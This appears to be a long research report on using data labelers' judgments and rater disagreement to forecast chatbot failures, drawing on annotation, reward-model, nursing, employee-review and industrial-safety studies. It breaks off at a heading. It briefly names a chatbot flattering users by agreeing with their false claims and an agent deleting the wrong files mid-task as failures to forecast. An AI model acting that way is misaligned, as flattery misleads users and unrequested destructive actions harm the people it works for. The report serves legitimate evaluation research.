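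Disagreement among raters can help a forecaster even when the model didn't cause it. Suppose a company plans to audit its chatbot after release for flattery of false claims. Before release, three raters read an answer that begins "What an original theory!" and then gently corrects the user. One rater counts it as flattery and two don't. The auditors will have the same trouble, because the definition of flattery doesn't settle whether such answers count, so the company should clarify the forecasting question before it collects forecasts.

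### Disagreement and model error

Bazaid and Zubiaga used their Arabic comments to test whether models make more mistakes where raters disagree. On 1,347 comments set aside for the test, they compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, four language models built for Arabic, and two smaller models, MARBERT and AraBERT, which they had trained on the raters' majority labels. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra the raters' definition of sexism and some examples. They counted a model's label as wrong when it differed from the one chosen by most of the three raters.

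GPT-5.6 Terra and the two smaller models were wrong on 30–45% of the comments that raters disagreed on and 9–23% of those they rated unanimously, depending on the model and dialect. The difference was statistically clear for all three models in every dialect and in the combined test.

However, the models made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra did worst on comments that only one rater had called sexist, flagging 51–59% of them. The smaller models did worst on comments that two raters had called sexist, missing 31–56% of them. The same difference appeared when the raters were unanimous. In the combined test, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 18–23% of the comments that no rater considered sexist and missed only 7% of those that all three did, while the smaller models flagged 12–14% and missed 20–22%. This difference was not visible in the models' overall scores. On macro-F1, a measure that weighs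 false alarms and misses for both labels and has a maximum of 1, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and AraBERT 0.77.

Whether a model flags harmless comments or misses sexist ones would matter a great deal to users. One of the researchers read and sorted 245 errors, including 89 harmless comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had flagged but both smaller models had passed. Of these, 35 told women to behave religiously or modestly, including one that told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. A website that used GPT-5.6 Terra to delete sexist comments might therefore anger many religious users. A search for disagreement among the raters would have missed 23 of the 35, because all three raters had labeled them not sexist. It would also have missed 35 of the 73 sexist comments that only the smaller models failed to flag, since the raters had been unanimous on those too.

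The link between rater disagreement and model errors was weaker for the four Arabic language models. In the combined test, their error rates were only 7 to 13 percentage points higher on contested comments than on unanimous ones. On Egyptian comments the difference almost vanished or reversed, because the models flagged many comments that every rater considered harmless. Disagreement seems to predict the mistakes of a fairly good model, which fails mostly on hard cases, better than those of a model with a strong bias.

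#### Predicting which items will divide raters

A company might try to save money by having a model predict where raters would disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga tried two ways of training the smaller models on individual votes. One taught the model to predict the share of raters who called each comment sexist, and the other taught it to predict each rater's label separately. Neither clearly changed how well the models matched the majority. Training on vote shares brought their predictions closer to the raters' votes on contested comments but usually made them worse on unanimous ones, apparently because the models became less confident about everything.

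Neither method reliably identified the contested comments. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested comment above a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The smaller models scored between 0.58 and 0.67, while a simple program that used only the words in each comment scored about 0.59. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.54 to 0.62 when the researchers asked it to predict the votes, so a company that replaces its raters with an automated grader can't assume that the grader will be uncertain about the same comments that would have divided the raters.

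Information about the raters may help more. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted how offensive people would find a text. When they added the raters' demographic details and answers to a short survey about online life to the text, their error in predicting the spread of ratings fell by 33%. A company would need to collect this information carefully, especially from contract workers who may fear how it will use their answers.

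Models that imitate individual raters are less accurate for people who often disagree with other raters. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets by hiding some of each person's ratings and having the algorithms predict them. For each standard deviation increase in a rater's disagreement with others, the mean squared error rose by 0.025 on a 0-to-1 rating scale, equivalent to about 250 on a 0-to-100 scale. Having more ratings from a person did not significantly improve the predictions.

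This result is partly unsurprising, because the algorithms learn partly from other people's ratings and so should do worse with someone who rates differently. Some dissenters may also be careless, and nobody can predict random clicks. The study is correlational and doesn't separate these explanations. Still, it gives companies a reason not to replace a panel of raters with a model of the panel, since the model is likely to be least accurate about the people who see something the others don't.

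#### Predicting raters' own errors

Measuring disagreement requires at least two ratings per item, which many companies don't buy. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) used single ratings from a large commercial program for music, video and app searches. Raters saw one search and one result at a time and graded the match from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable". Experts who had helped develop the guidelines then audited the grades. The data covered 42,611 audited tasks by 751 raters in 23 countries.

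The researchers trained a model to predict which grades the experts would overturn. Its AUC was 0.75 for music and 0.65 for both video and apps. The best predictors included the raters' past error rates and experience, features of the task, and the time they spent on it. When auditors first checked the music grades the model considered most likely to be overturned, they corrected errors about 40% more efficiently.

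This was an industrial program, but it predicted the raters' errors rather than the product's failures. A grade counted as an error if it broke the guidelines, whether or not it matched what people searching for music wanted. A company that wants to use disagreement among raters as a warning could still use the method to remove some careless ratings first.

#### Preference ratings and reward models

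For chatbots, the most relevant ratings are comparisons between two answers. Companies use these comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as raters would, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Faults in the reward model can therefore carry over to the released chatbot.

Disagreement may cause some of those faults. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of comparisons reflecting opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text. This is possibly because, if half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer thorough ones, length no longer predicts their choices, but the model can still score well by learning that both groups like bullet points. Stating in advance which quality a comparison was about helped avoid the problem.

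*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate reward model to check the comparisons in public training datasets. In a noticeable minority of pairs, the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that the dataset labeled as worse. Some of those labels came from averaging people's scores and others from GPT-4. The check can't show whether the label or the reward model was wrong, but it could help a company choose which pairs to rate again.

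Researchers can train a reward model to predict how much raters' judgments will vary as well as which answer they will prefer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with four public datasets that contain more than one judgment of each comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. These datasets would be a good starting point for outsiders studying disagreement about chatbots. The paper tests its method on RewardBench, an offline evaluation, so to learn about failures after release, outsiders would also need to know how users reacted to the same models.

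### From model error to failure after release

Models err where raters disagree, but several problems weaken the inference that disagreement predicts failure after release. One is the definition of error. If two of three raters call a comment harmless and a model flags it, the researchers count a mistake, even though the third rater would agree with the model. On such a contested comment, a randomly chosen rater contradicts the majority one time in three. GPT-5.6 Terra and the two smaller models did so 30–45% of the time, which is not much worse. Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that much of the apparent error on these comments is real disagreement among people. Part of the correlation between rater disagreement and model error therefore comes from how the researchers defined error.

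The majority may also be wrong. The Arabic study found 19 misclassified comments that made derogatory generalizations about women, though most raters had labeled them not sexist. On 14 of them, one rater had dissented. A company that scored its model against the majority would mark the model wrong whenever it agreed with those dissenters.

Test items also differ from what users send. Bazaid and Zubiaga deliberately chose more comments that looked sexist. A screening model had flagged 42% of their sample but only 17% of all the comments they collected. Such choices can greatly change how useful disagreement appears. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of contested items and 15% of unanimous ones. If a third of the items are contested, as in the Arabic data, the contested items account for 57% of the errors. If only a tenth of real traffic is contested, they account for 23%. A company that examined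 only contested items would then miss most of the errors.

Finally, raters can agree because they all miss the same problems. Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a group targeted by an offensive statement often judge it differently from the majority, but may make up a small fraction of the raters. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the workforce and five randomly chosen people rate each item. About 90% of items will have no rater from the group. Ratings on those items may be unanimous because nobody who would object was asked. Adding more raters with the same background won't help much, and if the company asks these raters for forecasts, they are likely to miss the same failures.

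Disagreement among raters may similarly fail to reveal flattery, since raters can be drawn to flattering answers too. A new version of a chatbot could then be more flattering than the last even though raters disagree less about its answers. A company that treated low disagreement as a sign of safety would wrongly conclude that the new version was safe.

Gordon and colleagues make the best case that disagreement among raters matters after a model is released. They asked why software that detects toxic comments often does very well on tests but makes mistakes that users and the press criticize. The usual test compares the software's output with the majority label, but they compared it with an estimate of each rater's stable opinion. On a well-known toxicity dataset for which developers had reported an AUC of 0.95, even a program that predicted every majority label would score only 0.73 on the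 new measure. Scores barely changed on tasks where people mostly agree, such as recognizing objects in pictures.

This result plausibly explains why a product with excellent test scores might disappoint many people. A website has to either remove a comment or leave it up, so when people disagree about the comment, some will object to either choice. But the calculation uses raters as stand-ins for users. To test the explanation, researchers would need to check whether products with more disagreement in their test data later had more complaints, reversals or other signs of failure.

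### Ratings and user behavior in search engines

Search engines are a promising source of such evidence because the companies that run them pay people to rate results and can also see what users do. In *How well does result relevance predict session satisfaction?* (2007), Scott Huffman and Michael Hochster of Google examined whether ratings of individual results could predict a user's satisfaction with a whole search session, which might include several searches. They called the relationship "surprisingly strong". According to *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008), a blog post about the work, their measure combined the ratings of the first three results for the user's first search, using a different formula when the user was trying to reach a particular website. Including more information about the search improved the predictions.

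This gives some support to the idea that paid raters can anticipate users' reactions, but it concerns how highly raters scored the results rather than how much they disagreed. Judging whether a page answers a search is also simpler than judging a long conversation with a chatbot.

The way a company asks for ratings seems to matter. Clarke and Vtyurina (2020) cite earlier findings that people who compare two results side by side work faster and more consistently than people who grade one result at a time, and that their judgments better match users' clicks. Seeing two results together may help raters consider what the user might want. Someone who searches for "mercury" could want the planet, the metal or the singer, and a rater who sees only a page about the planet may not think of the others.

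*User intent and assessor disagreement in web search evaluation* (Kazai, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to linking disagreement among raters to failures in deployment. It compared rater disagreement with measures based on users' clicks. According to a summary in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015), trained raters appeared to agree more with one another and were also more likely to agree with users' clicks. Disagreement was also lower in side-by-side comparisons.

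This gives a company some reason to prefer trained raters, but it doesn't show that agreement is a sign of accuracy, because training could improve both without either one predicting the other. A difference between groups of raters also doesn't show which searches, or which new version of a search engine, will disappoint users. *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation* notes that researchers often take agreement between crowd workers as a sign of quality without having systematically verified that it is.

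Other research on search suggests that disagreement may matter less when a company only wants to know which of two systems is better. Early studies, also summarized in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, found that disagreement had only minor effects on comparisons between search engines when raters marked results as either relevant or irrelevant. Later work found that it did affect comparisons that used finer grades. If a similar pattern holds for chatbots, raters could disagree about many individual answers and still pick the better version, but they might not be able to tell the company whether that version was good enough to release.

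User behavior is also an imperfect standard. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tracked people's eyes as they searched and compared their clicks with raters' judgments. Clicks were informative but biased. They were a poor measure of a result's absolute quality, but reasonably accurate on average at showing which of two results a user preferred. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up clicks suggests that chatbot companies should be at least as careful in interpreting user feedback.

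None of these studies tests whether disagreement among raters before a release predicts failures after it. Researchers who study recommender systems or companies that run private A/B tests may have checked this, since such companies often have both raters' judgments and records of failures after release. For chatbots, it remains a reasonable guess that disagreement predicts failures.

Until somebody tests whether disagreement among raters predicts a model's failures, a company can use it to decide where to look for them. The company could have similar raters judge the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts, under the same instructions, and check whether they disagree more about any topic. Suppose the share of split votes on medical answers rises from 10% to 25%. The company should first rule out careless raters and unclear rules, then ask the dissenters what they saw, and perhaps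 show the contested answers to the labelers who will make forecasts. It should also give those labelers a random selection of unanimous answers, so that they don't judge the model only by its most disputed ones.

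## How well frontline workers foresee failures in other industries

No published study appears to compare how well different labelers foresee a model's failures, so the best guide to choosing which labelers to ask for forecasts is research on frontline workers in other industries. Hospital nurses have recorded how worried they were about their patients, employees have predicted how their companies would do, and chemical plant workers have rated the safety of their sites. Researchers then compared these judgments with what happened. The nurses did much better than the other two groups, and their working conditions suggest which labelers might do well.

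### Nurses' worry about their patients

Many hospitals calculate scores from vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing, to identify patients who are getting worse. Some also let a nurse call for help simply because she is worried. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) measured how accurate such worry was in four units of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota.

About 150 staff members helped design a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse didn't think the patient was deteriorating, while 2, 3 and 4 meant increasing worry. Nurses scored each patient at the start of a shift, which usually lasted eight hours, and updated the score if their view changed. The scores were not part of the medical record. The researchers collected 93% of the expected forms, which covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

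The nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations, either by giving a score of 3 or 4 or by giving a 2 and asking a clinician to come to the bedside. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined the records of each case and judged whether the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a physician's visit. At least two reviewers said yes in 380 cases, or 77%.

Transfers to intensive care were a harder test. Nurses gave a score of 3 or 4 about 17.8 times as often in the 24 hours before a transfer as at other times (a likelihood ratio of 17.8). For a score of 4 alone, the ratio was 40.4. The AUC was 0.92 or 0.96 out of 1, depending on how the researchers grouped the scores.

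Even so, few of the patients who worried their nurses went to intensive care within a day. The researchers put the baseline risk of a transfer at 0.15% a day, rising to 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4 and to 5.8% after a 4. Transfers were so rare overall that about 974 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 3 or 4 would not have gone to intensive care within a day.

The true base rate may have been higher. Romero-Brufau and colleagues counted 76 transfers in the 31,159 patient-shifts, or roughly 0.7% a day. At that rate, a likelihood ratio of 17.8 would imply about a 12% risk of transfer after a score of 3 or 4. Most of these warnings would still not have been followed by a transfer, but many of the patients were deteriorating and recovered without one, and a bedside visit takes little time.

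#### How the nurses may have influenced the outcomes

The nurses also acted on their worry. When a score rose to 2 or more, they contacted a clinician in 93–98% of cases, and the clinician came to the bedside in 29–43%. Their actions could have made their worry look more accurate than it was, if some patients went to intensive care because a nurse raised the alarm, or less accurate, if others avoided intensive care because a nurse got them treated in time.

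The problem is worse for another of the study's outcomes, calls to the rapid response team, a group of clinicians who treat patients in sudden decline. These calls made up 86 of the 169 outcomes the researchers took from medical records. A call came within 24 hours of 37% of scores of 3 or 4, and of 63% of scores of 4. But nurses often make these calls themselves, so a nurse who gives a 4 and then calls the team has partly predicted her own behavior. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites a review at one hospital in which bedside nurses usually made the calls.

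Labelers have little say over releases, so at first their forecasts would influence the outcome less than the nurses' worry did. The forecasts would have more influence once managers began to delay or repair models because of them.

#### Experience and unexplained worry

Reviewers confirmed 68% of the cases flagged by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those flagged by nurses with more. The difference was narrowly statistically significant. It reflects only false alarms, so it doesn't show whether new nurses overlooked more patients. Nurses may improve with practice, or the less able ones may leave within a year.

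Romero-Brufau and colleagues did not test whether nurses' worry improved on a score based on the same patients' vital signs, but they cite a Dutch study of surgical patients in which a structured list of the signs that make nurses worry improved on criteria based on vital signs. This is some evidence that worry adds predictive value beyond vital signs. Labelers' forecasts would likewise need to add predictive value beyond existing measures.

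*Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies and found 37 signs that made nurses worry about a patient, including noisy breathing, clammy skin and a certain look in the eyes. In 11 of the studies, nurses described knowing that something was wrong but being unable to say why. They sometimes worried before the patient's vital signs changed.

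The OpenAI testers who felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off were in a similar position. The Mayo scale let nurses report how worried they were without explaining why, and the researchers could later check whether the worry was justified. A company could likewise accept a labeler's probability without asking for a reason, as long as it had defined the outcome clearly.

### Employees' reviews of their companies

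A labeler who forecasts how a model will behave for millions of users must generalize from a small part of the model's work, whereas a nurse predicts what will happen to one patient she has seen. Employees generalize similarly when they predict how their whole company will perform. Glassdoor, a recruitment website where people review their employers anonymously, has collected many of these predictions by asking reviewers whether they expect the company to do better, worse or the same over the next six months.

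Hales, Moon and Swenson (2018), in *A new era of voluntary disclosure?*, studied 158,352 reviews of 1,265 companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. They scored each prediction in the reviews as −1, 0 or 1 and averaged the scores for each company and quarter. They compared each average with the company's results over two quarters, the second ending four to six months after the reviews. They accounted for the company's size, growth, past performance and several other factors.

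Companies with more optimistic employees went on to do better. A change from entirely negative to entirely positive predictions was associated with an increase in sales of up to 2.4% of the company's assets, or about 4.5% of average sales. It was also associated with an improvement of almost a fifth of a standard deviation in earnings surprises, the amounts by which profits differ from what analysts expected. Pessimism tended to come before larger write-downs and restructuring charges, which outsiders find hard to predict.

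These effects are modest. A change from entirely negative to entirely positive is nearly four standard deviations, so a more typical difference between companies would have about a fourth of the effect. But a typical company had only about five reviews per quarter. If so few people can add anything to the information in the accounts and share price, employees probably do know something useful.

Reviewers also rated their pay, work-life balance, career opportunities, company culture and senior managers. When Hales and colleagues analyzed these ratings together with the predictions, only the predictions were consistently associated with later performance. This gives some support to asking labelers for forecasts instead of averaging their ratings. A labeler may give high marks to a model she expects to cause trouble, just as an employee may like a company that is about to lose money.

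#### Which employees predicted best

Current employees' predictions were more closely related to results than former employees' were. Employees with more than three years at a company also did better than newer colleagues on most measures, though only some of the differences were statistically significant. Hales and colleagues think current employees did better than former ones because private knowledge of a company goes out of date after people leave. This gives an AI company a reason to prefer labelers who have recently worked on the current model, even over people who have labeled longer but on other projects.

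Huang, Li and Markov (2020), in *What Do Employees Know?*, found that employees' average predictions were more informative when they came from larger, more diverse and more knowledgeable groups. They also found that the predictions foreshadowed bad news more strongly than good news. That is encouraging for forecasting failures, although the bad news concerned business results, which depend on much more than product quality.

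#### Whether managers already knew

Employees' predictions would add little if managers already had the same information. Huang, Li and Markov tested this in another paper, *The Information Asymmetry between Top Management and Rank-and-File Employees* (2019). It compared 91,978 employee predictions with 11,686 annual earnings forecasts that managers at 994 companies had published. The predictions came from the 30 days before each forecast.

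When employees' predictions were more optimistic, earnings tended to exceed managers' forecasts by more, which suggests that managers did not know or did not use everything their employees knew. A rise of one standard deviation in optimism was associated with a change of 0.05 percentage points in the forecast error, about half the size of the average error. The relationship was weaker at companies with effective internal controls and at those where employees were more satisfied with senior management, perhaps because information reached senior managers more easily.

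The researchers think it unlikely that managers knew what their employees thought and deliberately left it out of their forecasts, because managers omitted employees' good news even when they had strong reasons to announce it. Among the studies of frontline judgment outside hospitals, this one comes closest to measuring what workers' judgments add to what managers already know. However, published forecasts are only a rough guide to what managers know, and an AI company's managers have test results that may already contain most of what labelers could tell them.

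#### Signs of misconduct in the text of reviews

Employees' written comments can also help predict misconduct. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang looked for words that were more common in Glassdoor reviews of companies that later broke laws or regulations than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They built a risk index from these words and tested it on separate data. The index helped predict violations and penalties even after they accounted for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage and past violations. It was most useful for longer-term risks, particularly at companies with little history of misconduct.

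Few of the reviewers reported a crime, but Campbell and Shang argue that employees often describe the conditions that lead to misconduct, such as pressure from superiors or badly designed incentives. At the bank Wells Fargo, where employees opened two million fake accounts, many more people would have known about the aggressive sales targets than about the fraud. Labelers may similarly notice that they have less time for each task, or that the rules now allow answers they used to forbid. Neither change proves that a model will fail, but a company could ask labelers about such changes when it asks them how likely a failure is.

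Labelers may still know less than these reviewers did. Most work for contractors and cannot see what the AI company is planning, whereas a Glassdoor reviewer may hear about lost customers or attend a meeting about next quarter's goals. The reviews may also be unrepresentative, because reviewers choose whether to write and over 40% of the reviews in the study by Hales and colleagues came from the retail and business services industries. A company could avoid the self-selection by questioning all its labelers.

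### Safety surveys at industrial sites

Employers in dangerous industries often ask workers about safety, hoping to prevent accidents. Researchers use the term "safety climate" for workers' shared view of how their employer handles safety. In a typical survey, workers say whether they agree, for instance, that managers are strict about safety even when work is behind schedule.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of earlier studies. In 11 sets of results covering 448 organizations or groups, a better safety climate was correlated with fewer injuries afterwards (−0.24). In ten sets covering 251 groups, fewer past injuries were correlated with a better climate (−0.29). Injuries therefore predicted the climate better than the climate predicted injuries, though the researchers called the difference very small.

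A correlation of −0.24 means that the survey accounts for only about 6% of the variation in injuries, and some of that may reflect workers' memories of past accidents. Workers who have seen a colleague get hurt may give their site a low score, and if the site stays dangerous, more people will get hurt later. The survey would then seem to predict injuries without adding any information to the accident record. Labelers' forecasts could have the same problem. After a widely reported failure, labelers might correctly expect the next model to fail as well, but the company would already know about the earlier failure.

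Some questions predicted injuries better than others. More favorable views of managers' commitment to safety went with fewer later injuries (a correlation of −0.30), and this was the only topic with a reasonably consistent relationship across studies. For questions about safety procedures and communication, more favorable answers unexpectedly went with more injuries (correlations of about +0.19), but these correlations came from only four sets of results, which varied widely.

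#### How quickly a survey goes out of date

Beus and colleagues also found that safety climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, examined this month by month at a multinational chemical company. They matched a 2007 survey of 7,467 employees at 42 sites with more than 14,000 incidents over four years. The more serious incidents included broken bones and damage of $10,000 to $150,000, while minor ones included small cuts and less expensive damage.

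The table shows how much of the variation in incident rates the survey explained after the researchers accounted for differences between sites, such as their hazards and region. Each period starts just after the survey.

| Period after the survey | More serious incidents | Minor incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 10.8% | 1.8% |
| First 2 months | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| First 3 months | 5.3% | 4.3% |
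| First 4 months | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| First 12 months | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| First 24 months | 0.9% | 5.4% |

Bergman and colleagues concluded that the survey predicted the more serious incidents for only three months, but minor ones for at least two years. They suggest that the company may have fixed the causes of serious incidents, which would have made the survey out of date for those incidents, but not the causes of minor ones.

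The figures are less certain than they look. With only 42 sites and many other factors in the analysis, even a meaningless survey score would explain about 2% of the variation on average. Most of the later figures for serious incidents are no higher than that, and those for minor incidents are not much higher. The researchers acknowledge that they may have read too much into small changes. They also could not study the worst accidents, such as deaths and permanent disabilities, because there were too few.

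A survey of workers is likely to become less useful as conditions change, and AI models change faster than chemical plants. A labeler's forecast about a version she rated in March may be of little use for a version released in June after more training. The company should survey labelers shortly before the release, about the version it plans to release, even if this means surveying the same people again.

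#### General and specific questions

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) compared 12 individual questions from the same company's survey, this time with data from 62 sites. Agreement that the site did "a good job of routine housekeeping" had a correlation of −0.42 with the more serious spills and other environmental incidents over the following year. Agreement that people promptly corrected health and safety problems had a correlation of −0.29. Agreement that workers always stopped to assess hazards before a job, or that managers focused on safety in audits and inspections, had almost no relationship with these incidents.

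Workers can easily see whether a site is tidy, whereas a question with "always" in it can lead them to repeat what the rules require. A labeler may also be more reliable on what she has seen, such as how often a model invents sources, than on whether the company takes accuracy seriously. But some of the results may be due to chance. For environmental incidents alone, Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations and found seven that were statistically significant, when about five would be expected by chance. The housekeeping result is the most convincing because housekeeping accounted for four of the seven significant correlations and had similar results for fires and explosions.

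### Why counts of near misses are hard to interpret

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, such as a roof fall in an empty part of a mine. The number of near misses on record depends on both how often they happen and how often people report them. A rise can be a warning that a site has become more dangerous, or it can mean that workers have become more willing to speak up.

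In *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) studied near misses at 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017. After adjusting for hours worked, they found that each additional near miss raised the odds of a fatal event at the same mine the next year by 3%. American mines must report serious near misses, including unplanned explosions and roof falls, so these counts probably depend less on workers' candor than voluntary reports do.

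Even in mining, the number of near misses reported seems to have depended partly on how willing people were to report them. In the year after a fatal event, mines reported 67% more near misses, but none of the three kinds of injury rose by a statistically significant amount. The increase is more likely to have come from people becoming more alert and more willing to report after a death than from mines becoming more dangerous, which should have raised injuries too.

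More incident reports can be a good sign. Yorio and colleagues cite research on commercial aviation that linked more incident reports to fewer deaths. They also cite construction studies in which efforts to cut already low injury numbers to near zero were associated with a greater likelihood of deaths, possibly because people had learned to hide problems. At the chemical company, the safety survey did not predict near misses, and Bergman and colleagues suspect that sites applied the definition of a near miss differently.

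An AI company would face the same difficulty if it counted the concerns that labelers volunteered. Suppose labelers raised 40 concerns about the last version of a chatbot and 80 about the new one. The new version may be worse, or the company may have added a "report a problem" button, thanked people for using it, or hired more labelers. If the number instead fell to 10, the model may have improved, or labelers may have stopped reporting concerns because they thought nobody was listening.

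The Mayo Clinic study largely avoided this problem because nurses scored each patient on every shift, including the thousands who didn't worry them. A recorded score of 0 is much more informative than no report. Asking each labeler the same question about each model version would have the same advantage. Labelers could still answer dishonestly, but the company would at least know how many had seen the model and reported no concern.

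Warnings also need to concern the kind of failure being forecast. Yorio and colleagues cite a study of 23,000 serious incidents which found that less severe incidents could reveal the causes of worse ones, but only when both involved the same hazard. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that a site's injury rates did not effectively predict its risk of catastrophe. Likewise, a company can learn little about dangerous medical advice from clumsy phrasing. A company worried about wrong doses should look at dosing errors and ask pharmacists.

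### Which labelers to ask

Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest why nurses might be good at recognizing patients in danger. Citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, they write that people learn to recognize patterns when they see them repeatedly and get rapid, consistent feedback. A nurse sees many patients and often learns within hours whether a worry was justified.

Seeing the whole case probably helps too. Byrne and colleagues reviewed 22 articles about nurses' worry and concluded that the worry depends on "knowing" the patient. A nurse who has cared for someone for several days can notice that he is quieter than usual, which a doctor who visits for five minutes may miss.

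The Mayo study did not vary these conditions, so it can't show that they caused the nurses' success. It also doesn't show whether the nurses relied on intuition or careful reasoning. But the conditions are plausible causes, and the better results of experienced nurses and long-serving employees are consistent with them. The table compares the five kinds of labeling work on each condition, using labelers' descriptions of their work rather than measurements of how well they forecast.

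| Kind of work | Repeated exposure | Feedback during the work | Sight of the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | High, often across many subjects | Other raters' choices or an auditor's corrections | Often a single exchange |
| Writing and applying rubrics | Moderate, because each task takes longer | Reviewers' comments on the rubric or grade | One task in full |
| Expert review | Moderate, within one field | The expert can often check the facts | A full answer, but not what the user does with it |
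| Adversarial testing | High for failures, low for ordinary use | Immediate, because the model either fails or doesn't | The full exchange, though an unusually hard one |
| Checking agents' work | Low, because each task is long | Whether the agent completed the simulated task | A long task from start to finish, but in an invented company |

None of the five clearly meets all the conditions. People who compare answers get the most practice, but they seldom see how a conversation develops. Those who check agents' work see much more of each case but review fewer cases. The company might start with people who compare answers when the fault is frequent and shows in a single answer, such as refusing harmless requests. It would do better to ask people who check agents' work about a failure such as an agent deleting the wrong files halfway through a long task.

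The biggest difference between data labelers and frontline workers in other industries is probably the feedback they get. Adversarial testers learn at once whether a request made the model fail, but not whether ordinary users will ever send anything like it. A rater whose choices an auditor corrects may learn to predict the auditor's corrections. If the guidelines allow an answer that users will hate, this feedback could even make her worse at forecasting failures.

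Probably few labelers find out what happened after a model's release. Labelers whom journalists interviewed often didn't know whose model they were working on or where their work went, so they may read about a chatbot's failure in the news without realizing that they rated it. This is an inference from a few dozen interviews, and some contractors may tell their workers more. A company could check this by asking its own labelers whether they had learned how any model they rated turned out, and how they found out.

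Some labelers are better placed than most to forecast a model's failures. Raters who work on a product that is already public, as some at GlobalLogic do, can compare their impressions with the public's reaction. Katya, who graded what seemed to be real conversations, could see how users responded. The linguistics expert who tested OpenAI's o3 and then GPT-5 could compare one model with the next. If a company can question only a small group, it should begin with people like these, provided they have worked on the version it plans to release.

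The company should not pick all the labelers from one country or profession, because Huang and colleagues' findings support using diverse groups as well as knowledgeable ones. In the nursing study, reviewers confirmed about two thirds of the cases that beginners flagged, so that study doesn't justify leaving beginners out altogether. The company could include some newer labelers and record how long each person had worked on the model, to check later whether experience helped.

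The company could also give labelers the feedback they lack, although releases alone would provide it slowly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a labeler who was told how each one turned out would have had only five chances to learn, as many as a nurse may get in a week. Audits of the version already in use could provide much faster practice. Each week, labelers could estimate what share of sampled conversations contained invented facts or excessive praise, then see what the auditors found. They would become familiar with real users' conversations, and the company would learn whose estimates were accurate before it relied on anyone's forecast of a new release.

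## Asking labelers for probabilities and scoring their answers

Suppose a company plans to ask 100 labelers who worked on the new version of its chatbot whether an audit within 60 days of release will find the chatbot flattering users by agreeing with their false claims in more than 2% of conversations. The company still has to decide what form the answers should take and whether to pay more for accurate ones. Researchers have studied both questions with nurses, students, sports fans and online workers, rather than labelers.

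The survey can start with an easy question about how worried labelers are, then ask for a reason, and then for a probability. In some methods, labelers also guess how other labelers will answer.

| Answer | What the company gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Worry score from 0 to 4 | A sign of unease, even from people who can't explain it | A few seconds, but the score doesn't correspond to any particular probability |
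| Reason in the labeler's own words | A lead to test or a fault to repair | A few minutes, plus the time of whoever reads it |
| Probability for the defined question | A forecast that it can pool and later score | Some training and more careful thought |
| Guess about others' answers | A way to spot a minority view that is more common than people expect | An extra question that some people find hard |

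### Worry scales

The Mayo Clinic's nurse-worry scale is a good model for the opening question. Romero-Brufau and colleagues developed it in ten focus groups. They first considered seven levels, but the staff preferred five because they found them easier to tell apart. A company could use 0 and 1 for versions a labeler would be content to see released, and 2 to 4 for increasing worry. It should describe each level in words, because labelers may otherwise give different scores to the same degree of worry.

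To see how consistently nurses used the scale, the researchers had a senior nurse independently score some of the same patients. In 611 comparisons, the two nurses gave the same score 70% of the time and agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. Chance alone could produce agreement that high. Across the whole study, nurses gave about 98% of patients a 0 or 1 at the start of a shift, and two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about 96% of the time. The comparison may have included a larger share of seriously ill patients, which would make chance agreement lower.

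The company should ask labelers for a reason after the score but not require one, since nurses often knew that something was wrong before they could say what. It could also invite labelers to paste in an answer that worried them, which would give engineers a specific example to examine.

Researchers could work out what each nurse's score meant because they had more than 31,000 patient-shifts to compare with the outcomes. A company that releases five major updates a year has too few outcomes to tell whether an average worry score of 3 means a 10% chance of failure or a 50% chance. A worry scale is enough if the company only wants to know what to test and can test it easily. If several pharmacists give a model's medical answers a 3, for example, the company can test another 500 medical answers the next day. But a manager who must decide whether the risk of a failure justifies a delay needs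 a probability.

### Probabilities, given in private

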